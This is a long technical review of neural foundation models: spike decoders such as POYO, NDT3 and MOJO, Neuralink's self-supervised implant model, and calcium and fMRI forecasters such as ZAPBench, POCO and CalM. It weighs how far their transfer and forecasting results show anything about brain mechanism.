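The first of the five tests is whether a model still predicts well in conditions that differ in kind from its training data. This test suits models of spiking activity, because researchers value them largely for transferring to new recordings. *RPNT* (Fang, Canfield and colleagues, 2026) tested a decoder of monkey reaching on new sessions, types of task, monkeys and recording sites. A new session with the same monkey changes some of the recorded neurons, while a new monkey changes all of them but usually not the task. The test is most informative when the behaviour or brain area is new, because only then does what the neurons are doing change.

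### Two ways to handle unfamiliar neurons

The first Neural Data Transformer (NDT), from 2021, modelled one recording at a time. Each token held the spike counts of all the neurons in one time bin, so the input layer was built for that recording's neurons and didn't fit any other recording. Two models from 2023, POYO and NDT2, removed this restriction, and most current models are based on one of them. POYO made every spike a token. NDT2 split the counts in each time bin into patches, each covering a group of neurons, and was trained on about 250,000 reaching trials from about a dozen subjects.

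If 100 neurons fire 500 spikes in one second of recording, POYO starts with 500 tokens, each made up of a unit embedding and a time. It then applies cross-attention, which uses the attention formula given earlier but takes its queries from one set of vectors and its keys and values from another. Here the queries come from a fixed set of learned vectors, each assigned to a moment in the window, and the keys and values come from the 500 spikes. This produces one vector per query, however many spikes or neurons there were. Several layers of ordinary attention then pass information among these vectors. To decode the hand's velocity at 400 milliseconds, the network forms another query for that moment, applies cross-attention again, and converts the result into a horizontal and a vertical speed. POYO+ decodes many variables this way, with a separate final layer for each.

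*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy case in which one noisy neuron fires when the hand moves left and another fires when it moves right. Suppose each left spike contributes −1, each right spike contributes +1, and cross-attention weights all spikes equally. Three left spikes and one right spike then average (−3 + 1)/4 = −0.5, which the readout converts into a leftward movement. In a new monkey, the shared network can still compute this average, but nothing in it indicates which of the new neurons should count as −1. The embeddings have to supply that information, and it has to come from the new monkey.

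A simple calculation shows roughly how much data this takes. Suppose a neuron fires an average of three spikes during a movement in its preferred direction and one during the opposite movement, with Poisson variation. After one leftward movement, the best guess about whether the neuron prefers left or right is wrong about 23 per cent of the time. After five, it is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. A network can learn the rule for guessing, including the typical rates of three and one, from recordings of other monkeys. Those recordings cannot reduce the errors further, because the errors come from the new neuron's own noise.

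The NDT line identifies neurons by their position in the input. NDT3 (Ye and colleagues) takes spike counts from electrode channels, each of which may pick up several neurons. For an array of 100 channels, it splits the counts in each 20-millisecond bin into four patches of up to 32 channels and multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix. The fifth channel of a patch therefore has the same weights in every animal, although the neurons there differ. NDT2 compensates with learned tokens for the session and the subject. *Cross-Modal Representational Knowledge Distillation for Enhanced Spike-Informed LFP Modeling* (Erturk, Hashemi and Shanechi, 2025) instead uses a separate learned vector for each patch in each session. With this and other changes, its model, trained on 226 sessions from 16 subjects, decoded behaviour better than NDT2.

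NDT3 has no session-specific parameters. It puts the neural tokens for each time step into one long sequence, together with one token for each dimension of behaviour, and predicts each token from the earlier ones. For decoding, researchers set the behaviour tokens to zero so that the model cannot just extrapolate from earlier movement. To adapt the model to a new monkey, they adjust all of its weights.

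*SPINT* (2025) uses a shared network to compute each unit's embedding from a stretch of its unlabelled activity, and its decoder treats the units as an unordered set, as *Brain-Conditioned Action Policies for Neural Motor Decoding* (2026) describes it. It therefore needs neither fixed positions nor fitted embeddings. But if the left and right neurons in the toy case were perfect mirror images, no amount of unlabelled activity would reveal which was which. SPINT must therefore rely on differences in firing that stay stable between recordings, an assumption more likely to hold across days in the same subject than in a new subject.

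### One network, many masks

Zhang and colleagues introduced multi-task masking in 2024 in *Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*. The method uses four kinds of mask, which hide future time bins, scattered neurons, whole regions, or some of the neurons in a region. With the fourth kind, the network must predict the hidden neurons from the rest of their region. Each training step uses one kind of mask, and an extra token marks which one. After training, a researcher can choose a mask to suit the question, such as hiding all the hippocampal cells to test how well activity in the cortex and thalamus predicts theirs.

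The answers do not establish which regions communicate, because two regions that receive the same input from a third can predict each other well without any connection between them. Masking is also not an intervention, since it hides activity from the network but changes nothing in the animal. Andre and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the prediction of neural activity "a direct lens on how information flows through the brain".

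*Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025) introduces this model's successor, NEDS, which is trained with behaviour masked as well as neural activity. Masking behaviour trains the network to decode, masking neural activity trains it to encode, and partial masks train it to fill in either from a mixture of both. The same weights can then predict movement from activity and activity from movement, but this doesn't show which one causes the other.

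The ranking of these designs depends on the data. When Mao and colleagues compared decoders on monkey reaching, NEDS did worse than a small recurrent network. On their mouse recordings, where the task was to identify which natural scene the mouse was viewing, NEDS reached 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for the standard version of POYO.

### How much pretraining helps on a new animal

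The fairest comparison is between a model pretrained on many animals and a good model trained only on the test animal. Andre and colleagues pretrained models on 126 mice and tested them on 13 others. They also tuned a range of networks separately on each test session. The table gives the best pretrained result and the best single-session result on six of their ten tasks.

| Task (measure) | Best model trained on one session | Best pretrained model |
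|---|---|---|
| Licking (deviance explained) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Choice (balanced accuracy) | 64% | 69% |
| Wheel speed (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Whisker movement (R²) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Filling in hidden neurons (bits per spike) | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Forecasting (bits per spike) | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Pretraining usually helps, but the gains are modest except for licking. The multi-task masking model was best at filling in missing activity, but two models fitted to a single session forecast better. The pretrained NDT was best at forecasting, but it was worse at filling in than LFADS, the single-session recurrent model that had misrepresented the simulated memory. If the networks had learned how the mouse brain produces its activity, one would expect that knowledge to help with both tasks.

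Andre and colleagues needed far less computing to adapt pretrained models than to tune single-session ones, an advantage the table doesn't show. But all 139 mice performed the same task, so the benchmark tests how well models transfer to new animals performing a familiar task.

Mao and colleagues tested decoders of hand velocity on monkey T, whose recordings were not in POYO's pretraining data. When they froze POYO's shared network and fitted only new embeddings, it reached an R squared of 0.81 for reaches from a central point to surrounding targets and 0.70 for reaches to random targets. A small recurrent network trained from scratch on the same sessions did slightly better, with 0.84 and 0.74. POYO did better than the recurrent network, with 0.88 and 0.76, only after they adjusted all of its weights. Pretraining on other animals therefore helped the frozen network, but no more than about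 an hour of data from monkey T would have.

MOJO lets POYO-type models learn from recordings without behaviour labels. Spikes are hard to mask directly, because a stretch with its spikes deleted looks the same as one in which the neurons were silent. MOJO therefore first compresses each 20 milliseconds of spikes into a few vectors, then replaces the vectors in a random half of the time steps with a learned placeholder. The network predicts each neuron's spike count in those steps from the surrounding activity. MOJO adds the loss for these predictions to the loss for decoding behaviour. With MOJO, POYO's scores on monkey T rose to 0.91 and 0.80 after full adjustment, and to 0.84 and 0.75 with the shared network frozen.

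The method helps most when labels are scarce. In one session with monkey T, Mao and colleagues combined two labelled reaches with up to 32 unlabelled ones, and the decoder achieved more than 60 per cent of its score with full labels. With four labelled reaches, it achieved more than 75 per cent. The toy case suggests why. Unlabelled activity can show that certain neurons fire together, but not whether they prefer left or right. A single labelled reach then shows which direction the whole group prefers.

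One of their experiments comes close to testing a real change of conditions. They fine-tuned the decoder using labels only from the periods between cued reaches, when the monkeys made small spontaneous movements, and then used it to decode the cued reaches. For new sessions with a monkey from the pretraining data, R squared averaged 0.52. For a monkey not in that data, only three of six sessions exceeded 0.16. So the model could extrapolate from small movements to reaches in a monkey it had been pretrained on, but barely did so in a new one.

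Transfer between species looks weaker still. Mao and colleagues took a model pretrained on monkey reaching and trained it further on monkey reaching and mouse vision together. After full adjustment, it identified natural scenes with 94.6 per cent accuracy, against 94.1 for a model trained on mice alone, but it was slightly worse at identifying the direction of moving stripes. These averages come from only four test sessions, and scores on the scenes varied between sessions by more than two percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence for transfer is more convincing when the second species also uses motor cortex to move a hand. Pretraining on monkeys improves POSSM, a recurrent relative of POYO, at decoding attempted handwriting by people with implants.

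### NDT3 and the limits of scale

Larger datasets might overcome these limits, as they did for language models. NDT3 is the most thorough published test of this idea for motor decoding. Ye and colleagues pretrained it on about 1,750 hours of recordings (which they round to 2,000) from more than 30 monkeys and six people. This amounts to about a billion neural tokens, ten times the data of earlier models of this kind. The people were generally unable to make the movements, so the training data paired their neural activity with the movement a cue had told them to attempt or imagine. The largest version has 350 million parameters and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

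Ye and colleagues tested it on eight datasets. Four came from monkeys: a one-dimensional balancing task, finger positions, self-paced reaching, and the activity of 16 muscles during reaching and grasping. The other four came from people attempting to grip with a given force, move and click a cursor, control two cursors at once, or reach and grasp in seven dimensions. None of the test monkeys contributed to pretraining. The smaller human pretraining sets also excluded the people tested, but the full 2,000 hours included some of them, which may give the largest model an advantage on the human tasks.

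Fine-tuned versions of NDT3 predicted movement better than the same network trained from scratch when less than about an hour and a half of data from the task was available. With more data, the advantage disappeared. Neuroscientists can record an hour and a half of data in one or two sessions with a monkey, so pretraining adds little to an ordinary experiment. But a paralysed person has to calibrate a device before using it, and saving even a few minutes each day can matter a lot.

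More pretraining data helped only up to a point. Ye and colleagues averaged scores over 31 combinations of test dataset and amount of task data. A model with 45 million parameters improved as its pretraining data grew from 1.5 to 200 hours, but not beyond that. A version with 350 million parameters scored higher, but was not significantly better when pretrained on 2,000 hours than on 200.

A smaller experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests why. They gave several models the same 1.5 hours of recordings from the test sessions, which came mainly from one monkey. Adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys didn't improve performance, while adding 200 hours from the test monkey, recorded in separate experiments with similar movements, improved it slightly. With the full 2,000 hours, the 45-million-parameter model got worse, apparently because unrelated data interfered with learning the test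 task, and the larger model did no better than the model given 200 extra hours from the test monkey.

Ye and colleagues blame two features of the recordings. One is sensor variability, meaning that every implant samples different neurons and the sample changes over time. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, a 2023 study of six monkeys, found that the recorded neurons changed substantially over about 30 to 100 days, although the monkeys' movements stayed much the same. As a result, a decoder fitted on the first day became less accurate. The toy case shows why other monkeys' recordings can't fix this.

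The behaviour is also stereotyped, because most experiments consist of short, repeated trials. If a monkey reaches for one of eight targets, a decoder can score well by identifying the target and reproducing the average reach towards it, without learning how activity relates to direction and speed in general. Such a decoder should fail on movements it wasn't trained on. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of NDT3 did generalise poorly to behaviours missing from the fine-tuning data, and that more pretraining didn't help. They conclude that scaling up this type of model "seems unlikely to resolve" either problem. But *Neural Data Transformer 3*, a conference poster on the same model, suggests that performance on some tasks may still improve with more scale, provided the models grow too.

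Other studies report steadier gains from scale, but their data are more uniform. In *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025), the gains from pretraining grew as the number of sessions rose from 20 to 49 to 75. All the sessions came from three monkeys in one dataset, and the tests used two kinds of reaching. SPINT also improved with each additional day of training data. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* tested a larger network when it used NDT2 as a baseline on mouse recordings. An encoder with 44 million parameters gave much the same validation results as one with 12.9 million.

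Because neural data is expensive to collect and varied, *NeuroPB* (2026) pretrains a network on large collections of movement trajectories without neural activity. It then uses what the network learns to guide a decoder that has only limited paired recordings of neural activity and movement. This makes sense because part of what a decoder needs, such as how fast a hand speeds up and slows down during a reach, can be learned from movement alone.

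### Fifty thousand hours from people with implants

In October 2026 the brain-implant company Neuralink announced a model trained on a much larger collection, more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants in its clinical trials. The company gathered the recordings over more than two years, and most had no detailed labels, according to *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026). Neuralink used self-supervised training to build encoders that turn noisy, drifting signals into a steadier representation, which a decoder then converts into cursor movements.

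The main benefit is that decoders last longer. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on calibration, usually in daily sessions of around ten minutes, and some now need about ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration. One participant also set a company record for cursor control of 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39. This measure combines the speed and accuracy of selecting targets, but laboratories use different tasks for it, so the result is hard to compare with those from elsewhere.

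These gains come from transfer within a person. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, reports that the model searched for stable patterns in thousands of hours of each participant's own recordings. Neuralink hopes eventually to build a shared layer for the motor cortex from several participants' data, which would work for a new user almost immediately. But Łysoń notes that models trained on several people's pooled data have not yet improved live control. Neuralink's model used 25 times as many hours of recordings as NDT3, but the pattern is the same as in Ye and colleagues' small experiment, where only data from the same subject helped.

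### Whether transfer reveals something shared between brains

*Why neural foundation models work*, an April 2026 essay in The Transmitter, offers an explanation for why some transfer between animals occurs. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have found that collective patterns across many neurons often describe brain function better than specialised cells do. In the motor cortex, for example, the same neurons seem to be involved in both preparing and executing a movement, but they take part in a different pattern for each. Because these patterns are spread across so many neurons, researchers can recover them from almost any sample. The patterns are also similar in different animals that perform the same movement or explore the same environment, and often in related tasks. If so, a network trained on recordings from many animals can learn the common patterns, and for each new animal it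 only has to learn how the recorded neurons take part in them.

This account fits the design of the models well, since Mao and colleagues could decode a new monkey's movements by fitting little more than the unit embeddings. It also explains why unlabelled data is useful, since collective patterns can be detected from neural activity alone.

But by this account the models confirm a discovery that neuroscientists had already made with simpler tools. In 2023, *From monkeys to humans* transferred a decoder of muscle activity between two monkeys, and then from a monkey to a man with a spinal cord injury. It used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of neural activity in two subjects that match each other most closely over corresponding trials. This method requires no pretraining and no large network. The essay in The Transmitter uses the earlier findings to explain why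 the new models work. The new models extend the result to more animals and remove the need to match trials one by one. But none of the transfer results described here is a new discovery, which would require a shared pattern that nobody had found before and that researchers then confirmed by other means.

The 2023 study also shows how much such transfer can depend on a shared task. The man attempted to push with his wrist in eight directions, following a procedure designed to copy the monkeys' task almost exactly. He used the opposite arm, so the researchers mirrored his targets to make the same muscles correspond. Any brain that controls a wrist has to produce activity related to the wrist's force, so two brains could share the patterns a decoder needs simply because they were controlling the same movement, even if their circuits differed in other ways.

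In scaling tests, NDT3 benefited from recordings of the same monkey making similar movements, but once it had enough task data, 200 hours of recordings from other monkeys did not improve it further. The Transmitter acknowledges that most results so far come from fairly similar tasks, or from related regions during one task, and that neuroscientists cannot tell in advance which tasks will share patterns. It also points out that the models have no body, although the path from motor cortex to movement runs through the spinal cord and muscles and depends on attention and the state of the body.

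Shared movement doesn't explain all of the transfer. Ye and colleagues found that pretraining, mostly on motor cortex, also helped with recordings from an area that senses touch and limb position and from one that controls the eyes. One interpretation is that the shared patterns are more general than motor control. Another is that pretraining teaches a network skills that help with any recording of spike counts, such as how to average over noise and how quickly firing rates usually change. Researchers could test this by pretraining a network on artificial spikes with realistic rates and smoothness but no common patterns. If it adapted to new animals as well as NDT3 does, shared patterns would explain little of the transfer. To separate shared patterns from shared movement, researchers could compare animals that make the same movements for different reasons, such as reaching for a remembered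 target and for a visible one, and check whether anything transfers that the movement itself doesn't predict.

On present evidence, the spike models pass the first test for new days and, after calibration, for new animals doing familiar tasks, but they mostly fail it for new behaviours. Even a clear pass would not show how the circuit works, because a decoder could transfer perfectly from a monkey whose brain worked like network 1 to one whose brain worked like network 2.

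## Models that forecast calcium and fMRI activity

Most of the spike models above decode behaviour, which can be done without modelling how activity develops over time. Forecasting seems closer to mechanism, because what a neuron does next depends partly on the neurons connected to it. Calcium imaging suits this task because a microscope can record nearly all the neurons in a small animal's brain. But calcium signals change slowly, so a model can easily forecast them without representing anything about the circuit. A model's forecasting score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial forecast on the same data.

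### Forecasting a whole fish brain

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark built from a recording of one zebrafish larva, a young fish with a transparent brain. The recording covers 71,721 neurons over about two hours, with one image of the brain every 0.9 seconds. The researchers paralysed the fish and used electrodes on its tail to detect its attempts to swim, which in some parts of the session moved the scene projected beneath it. The session had nine conditions, including drifting stripes, flashes and complete darkness.

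A model receives the last 4 images (about 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes) and predicts every neuron's activity over the next 32 (about half a minute). Predictions are scored by mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded brightness. Eight conditions supply training, validation and test data. The ninth, in which the left and right halves of the scene turned light or dark, is used only for testing, to measure how well the models handle a new kind of stimulus.

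Two baselines need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average for the whole half-minute. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in other repeats of the stimulus. Neither uses information about other neurons.

The trained models mostly beat both baselines, but when forecasting 32 images ahead from the short context, they beat the stimulus average in only 53 of 120 runs. With the long context, four of the five models scored almost the same. One of these four, Time-Mix, predicts each neuron only from that neuron's own past, so ignoring the other 71,720 neurons barely lowered its score.

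The fifth type of model on the benchmark takes the video itself as input. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that can combine information from distant parts of an image. With the short context, its error on the next image was about 8 per cent lower than that of the best model trained on extracted traces. In the held-out condition it was about 6 per cent lower, but this advantage disappeared at longer horizons. With the long context, the error was at most 2 per cent lower, and only for the first few images. The U-Net also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

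To find out where the gain came from, Immer and colleagues made artificial films in which each cell was a uniform patch with the brightness of its trace. The U-Net's average error stayed at 0.0267, so the detail within each cell didn't matter. The error rose to 0.0272 when they assigned the traces to random cells. Since the arrangement of the cells mattered, they conclude that the U-Net uses information shared between cells. The increase is only about 2 per cent, and some of it may come from the microscope. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that light scatters between adjacent cells and that flickering stripes run through the images. A neighbour's trace can then contain some of a neuron's own signal, and shuffling the cells would destroy this overlap along with any real interaction.

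Another of their experiments suggests that the U-Net may be using the other neurons largely to track the timing of the stimuli. Including more of the brain in the input helped when the U-Net had few past images, but stopped helping somewhere between 16 and 64 images. Many of the stimuli repeat about every 64 images. Four images of one neuron are hardly enough to tell where a stimulus is in its cycle, but four images of the whole brain are enough, and so is a longer recording of the one neuron.

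Transfer between fish was no better than transfer between monkeys had been in NDT3's scaling tests. Pretraining on eight other larvae raised the forecasting error slightly, from 0.0257 to 0.0259, while 14 per cent more data from the same fish lowered it to 0.0253.

Software can now design these forecasting models without a neuroscientist. *Aster* (2026) describes an automated system that writes and revises programs. After 34 rounds, it matched the U-Net's error of 0.0182 when forecasting one image ahead, using 190 times less computing. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports expert-level forecasts of vertebrate neural activity from a similar system, but notes that improving a predictive model is different from discovering a causal mechanism.

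### The wiring of the same fish

After the recording, the ZAPBench team imaged the same brain with an electron microscope, at a resolution that shows individual synapses. The images contain about 190,000 cell bodies, some of which are not neurons, and a preliminary alignment matched about 45,000 cells to the calcium recording. Nobody had previously paired activity and wiring for a whole vertebrate brain. With both datasets, researchers could check whether the influences between neurons in a trained model match real synapses, or build a model with only the connections that exist. They could also identify the sensory cells and treat them as inputs, so that a model would not have to predict what the fish is about to see.

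In 2025 specialists were still correcting the wiring reconstruction by hand, and none of the forecasters described here uses it. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), who also worked on ZAPBench, instead tested the value of wiring on a simulated fish. Its circuit has 36 units that link the eyes to swimming commands. A language model wrote forecasting programs and revised them based on their error on three patterns of visual motion. The researchers then tested the programs on a fourth pattern.

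The best unconstrained programs forecast the familiar patterns better than standard methods did, but they failed on the fourth, new pattern, and the influences between their units did not match the real connections. When the search was constrained by a list of which connections exist, it found programs that could forecast the new pattern and recovered the signs and approximate strengths of the connections. This is strong evidence that a model can forecast accurately without capturing the real connections, and that anatomical data can help correct this. The conditions were favourable, though, because the circuit was small, its inputs were known and the list of connections was correct.

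The same simulation shows that the true mechanism can lose to a trivial baseline. Without its visual input, an exact copy of the circuit forecast worse than a constant average. To see why, take a neuron that keeps half its activity at each step and receives a steady visual input of 1:

x → 0.5x + 1

If a neuron keeps half its activity at each time step and receives a constant input of 1 from a stimulus, its activity settles at 2. A model that has the correct rule but not the input predicts 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, while a model that always predicts the average correctly predicts 2. A benchmark that withholds the stimulus can therefore rank a model with the right mechanism below one that predicts a constant.

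ZAPBench lets models use the stimulus, but it describes each condition with separate variables. TiDE, a model that relied on these variables, did badly in the held-out condition. The U-Net predicts from past activity alone. As the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) points out, the U-Net does not model how stimuli produce activity or how activity produces movement.

### How much the rest of the population adds

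ZAPBench tests models on one animal. Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, built a forecaster for many animals, and its design makes it possible to measure what other neurons contribute. One part of POCO is a small network that takes the last 48 frames of a single neuron, x, computes 1,024 intermediate features, h, and converts them into a forecast of the next 16 frames. The other part takes in the whole population and computes two lists of numbers for each neuron, γ and β, which rescale and shift the features:

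h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
forecast = W₂(γ ⊙ h + β) + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The same recent history can therefore lead to different forecasts in different brain states. For example, a neuron's activity might fade faster after a burst when the animal is running.

To compute γ and β, POCO cuts each neuron's trace into three tokens and adds the neuron's unit embedding to each. It then compresses all the tokens into eight vectors of 128 numbers using cross-attention, as POYO does. Each neuron's unit embedding serves as a query that retrieves its γ and β from these vectors. The influence of as many as 77,000 neurons thus passes through 1,024 numbers, which can encode the general state of the brain but at most a coarse picture of which cell influences which.

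Duan and colleagues used two collections of zebrafish recordings, one of mouse cortex and two of the worm *C. elegans*. The 16 frames span 3 to 15 seconds, depending on the microscope. In most recordings the animals behaved spontaneously. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of copying the last frame, so copying scores 0. For zebrafish, they forecast both the activity of individual cells and the first 512 principal components, which are weighted sums of all the cells' activity that capture as much of its variation as possible. The table compares POCO with its own single-neuron part, trained alone on the same sessions.

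| Data | Single-neuron part alone | POCO |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish (Deisseroth lab), components | 0.417 | 0.525 |
| Zebrafish (Ahrens lab), components | 0.370 | 0.440 |
| Zebrafish (Deisseroth lab), cells | 0.254 | 0.251 |
| Zebrafish (Ahrens lab), cells | 0.417 | 0.429 |
| Mouse cortex, cells | 0.409 | 0.420 |
| Worm (Zimmer lab), cells | 0.348 | 0.364 |
| Worm (Flavell lab), cells | 0.274 | 0.213 |

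Conditioning on the population clearly improves forecasts of the components, but it adds little for individual cells, and on one set of worm recordings it makes forecasts worse. Duan and colleagues write that POCO outperformed every baseline on individual zebrafish cells, but in the Deisseroth lab's fish, the single-neuron part alone did marginally better than the full model.

Even on components, only part of POCO's gain comes from the rest of the population. As a control, Duan and colleagues computed the conditioning from each component's own history alone. This raised the score in the Deisseroth fish from 0.417 to 0.463, so more than 40 per cent of POCO's improvement came from a more flexible model of each component by itself. In the Ahrens fish, the share was just over half.

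POCO was the best forecaster of real calcium signals. But when Duan and colleagues simulated activity from a network of 300 units with strong, known connections, several models that had done poorly on real recordings beat POCO. They suggest that real recordings are less stable and have more complicated noise, which POCO may handle better.

POCO can adapt to a new session from the same laboratory in less than 15 seconds by fitting new embeddings, and adjusting the whole network brings little or no further gain. But pretraining on one laboratory's zebrafish recordings lowered the score on the other laboratory's recordings, from 0.424 to 0.349 in one direction and from 0.497 to 0.464 in the other.

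POCO learned similar unit embeddings for mouse neurons in the same brain region, without any anatomical labels. Neurons from the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, formed an especially distinct group. Duan and colleagues compared embeddings only within recording sessions, to exclude differences between sessions, and found the same pattern in four training runs. However, they rescaled the similarities so that each region's lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, which hides how large the differences are. They also didn't test whether simpler properties, such as how quickly each neuron's signal fades, would group the neurons equally well.

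### A vocabulary for calcium traces

CalM, from April 2026, forecasts tokens instead of brightness. Its tokeniser converts every four frames of a neuron's trace into a vector and replaces the vector with the nearest of 128 learned codes. A decoder can rebuild the trace from the codes, with a correlation of about 0.95 even for mice outside the training data. A transformer then applies attention along two axes, so that each token draws on the tokens of all the other neurons at the same moment and on the same neuron's earlier tokens. It outputs a probability for each of the 128 codes at the next step.

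Xu and colleagues trained CalM on recordings from mice that saw a black or white cue in a Y-shaped maze and had to turn left or right according to a rule that occasionally changed. The dataset contains 273,770 neurons from 286 sessions with eight mice, and the researchers held out two of the mice for testing. CalM received the first 40 frames of each trial, about 7 seconds, and forecast the rest.

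On single sessions, CalM's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.40 with the recordings, compared with 0.29 for POCO and less than 0.20 for three general-purpose forecasters. With training on many sessions, the gap nearly closed, with 0.380 for CalM and 0.367 for POCO. On the two new mice, CalM scored 0.338 and POCO 0.332, a difference that could be due to chance. On new worms, POCO did better, with 0.197 against CalM's 0.160. The comparison in the maze is inexact because POCO forecast only 24 frames, while CalM continued to the end of the trial. It also lacks an obvious baseline, the neuron's average trace over the training trials, which might do quite well because every trial in the maze follows the same sequence.

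Part of the score comes from the smoothing that Xu and colleagues applied to each trace. Each smoothed value combined 15 per cent of the new frame with 85 per cent of the previous smoothed value. Such smoothing makes even pure noise predictable. Independent random numbers smoothed this way have a correlation of 0.85 with the next value and 0.52 with the value four frames later. When Xu and colleagues left the smoothing out, CalM's forecasting correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.30 and POCO's from 0.33 to 0.20. Decoding of the mice's movements did not get worse, which suggests that the smoothing had made forecasting easier without adding information about behaviour.

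CalM's neuron embeddings reflect what the neurons respond to in the task. In the embedding space, neurons strongly tuned to the cue were separated from those tuned to the choice, and the strength of cue tuning and choice tuning varied along roughly perpendicular directions. Xu and colleagues found the same arrangement in the two held-out mice, and it was much weaker when they shuffled the data.

A linear classifier identified a neuron's brain region from its embedding only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing among the six regions. With the embeddings of whole sessions, accuracy was 76 per cent. The contrast with POCO may be due to the number of regions recorded in each session. The session counts for the six regions add up to the total of 286, so each session apparently covered a single region, and its embedding could represent everything its neurons had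 in common, including their region. POCO's mouse sessions each covered several regions, which could be distinguished only by the unit embeddings.

### Why fMRI supports weaker claims

BrainLM (2023) was an early self-supervised model of fMRI. It learned from 6,700 hours of scans by filling in hidden stretches of the signal from several hundred brain regions, and it can also forecast later signal. Its successors have mostly changed the input or what the model predicts. Brain-JEPA (2024) predicts a learned summary of the hidden signal, and NeuroSTORM (2025) uses whole scan volumes instead of regional averages. Yang and colleagues class BrainLM as a general-purpose model, although it learned from fMRI alone. They also question whether the gains from scale seen in language models will extend to brain data.

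In 2024 Erfan Nozari and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear models of resting brain activity, using data that included fMRI scans from 700 people. The best were linear models that predict the next measurement from earlier ones. A large network's accurate fMRI forecasts are therefore evidence that it learned something about nonlinear circuits only if it beats such a linear model on the same scans.

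Pooling helps explain this result. Suppose each neuron in a region fires only when its input exceeds a threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An input of 0.3 activates 30 per cent of the neurons, and 0.6 activates 60 per cent. Each neuron's response is strongly nonlinear, but the total is proportional to the input. We therefore can't tell from a forecast of the total whether the individual neurons respond linearly.

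Blood flow can also respond a second later in one region than in another, while a neural signal crosses the brain in hundredths of a second. If region A drives region B but A's blood vessels respond more slowly, B's signal rises first. A forecaster would then use B to predict A, even though the influence runs from A to B.

### Controls for smoothness, shared activity and movement

Forecasting error can be low simply because the signal is smooth. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 for the probability that a neuron spikes in the next time step. If that probability averaged 0.01, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.01. Copying the last frame is a better baseline but still a weak one, since POCO's single-neuron part easily beats it without information about other cells. The fairest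 comparison, on unsmoothed data, is with a single-neuron model that is as flexible as the full model and has the same history.

Shared activity is harder to rule out, since unconnected neurons or brain regions can predict each other if they share an input. Suppose two unconnected neurons follow an animal's running speed. Speed has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and each neuron's signal is the speed plus independent noise of variance 1. A neuron's latest value then explains 20 per cent of the variance in its next value. Adding the other neuron's latest value raises this to 27 per cent, which looks like interaction. The latest running speed alone explains just over 40 per cent, and once a model includes it, neither neuron's latest value improves the prediction.

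The corresponding control gives the single-neuron model the stimulus, the animal's movements and the population's average activity, then tests whether adding particular other neurons still improves the forecast. POCO and CalM received no behavioural data during forecasting, so their scores cannot separate interactions between neurons from the effects of movement, and the mice in POCO's data were running freely on a treadmill. For calcium imaging, researchers should also exclude each neuron's close neighbours from the inputs, because light scattered between them could account for the gain.

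In experiments with repeated trials, researchers can test whether a forecast matches its own trial better than it matches others. Xu and colleagues did this for the principal components of CalM's forecasts, which matched their own trials much better. CalM therefore does more than reproduce an average trial. But trials also differ in the cue and the direction of the turn, so a stricter test would compare each forecast only with trials that share both. Any remaining advantage could still come from running speed or alertness, which vary between otherwise identical trials.

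Adding movement as an input can also hide real interactions between neurons. Some of the recorded neurons help cause the running, so running speed carries information about their recent activity. If these neurons also excite other recorded cells, including them may barely improve predictions of those cells in a model that already has running speed as an input, and a real connection will look like shared drive.

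## What the mouse visual cortex model learned about cell types and wiring

The second test is whether a model's parts and connections match anatomy that researchers have measured independently. This comparison is already possible in the mouse visual cortex, and the zebrafish recorded for ZAPBench may eventually allow it for forecasting models. Wang and colleagues trained their model only to predict neural responses to video, but its parameters also contain information about each neuron's visual area, cell type and connections to other neurons. This is the strongest published case that a predictive model can yield knowledge it was not trained on.

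### From video to predicted activity

The model has four modules. The first, the perspective module, corrects for eye position. A small network estimates the eye's rotation from camera footage of the pupil, and the module then traces rays of light between a simulated retina and the monitor. It outputs roughly the video that fell on that mouse's retina. The second, the modulation module, is a small recurrent network that converts running speed and pupil size into a continuously updated summary of the animal's state.

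The third module, the core, does most of the computation. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in the picture and across several successive frames, so they can detect patterns such as a moving edge. A recurrent network then combines these patterns with the behavioural summary and its memory of earlier frames. The core outputs 512 numbers for each location in the visual field, and each number gives the strength of one learned feature there.

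The fourth module, the readout, gives every neuron a position p in the visual field, 512 feature weights w and a baseline b:

predicted activity = exp(h(p) · w + b)

Here h(p) is the list of features at position p. If one neuron responds to vertical edges at the top left of the screen and another responds to them at the bottom right, the two would have similar weights but different positions. The model predicts each neuron's activity from only the video and the animal's behaviour. The formula has no term for other neurons, so the model has no connections between recorded neurons to compare with synapses.

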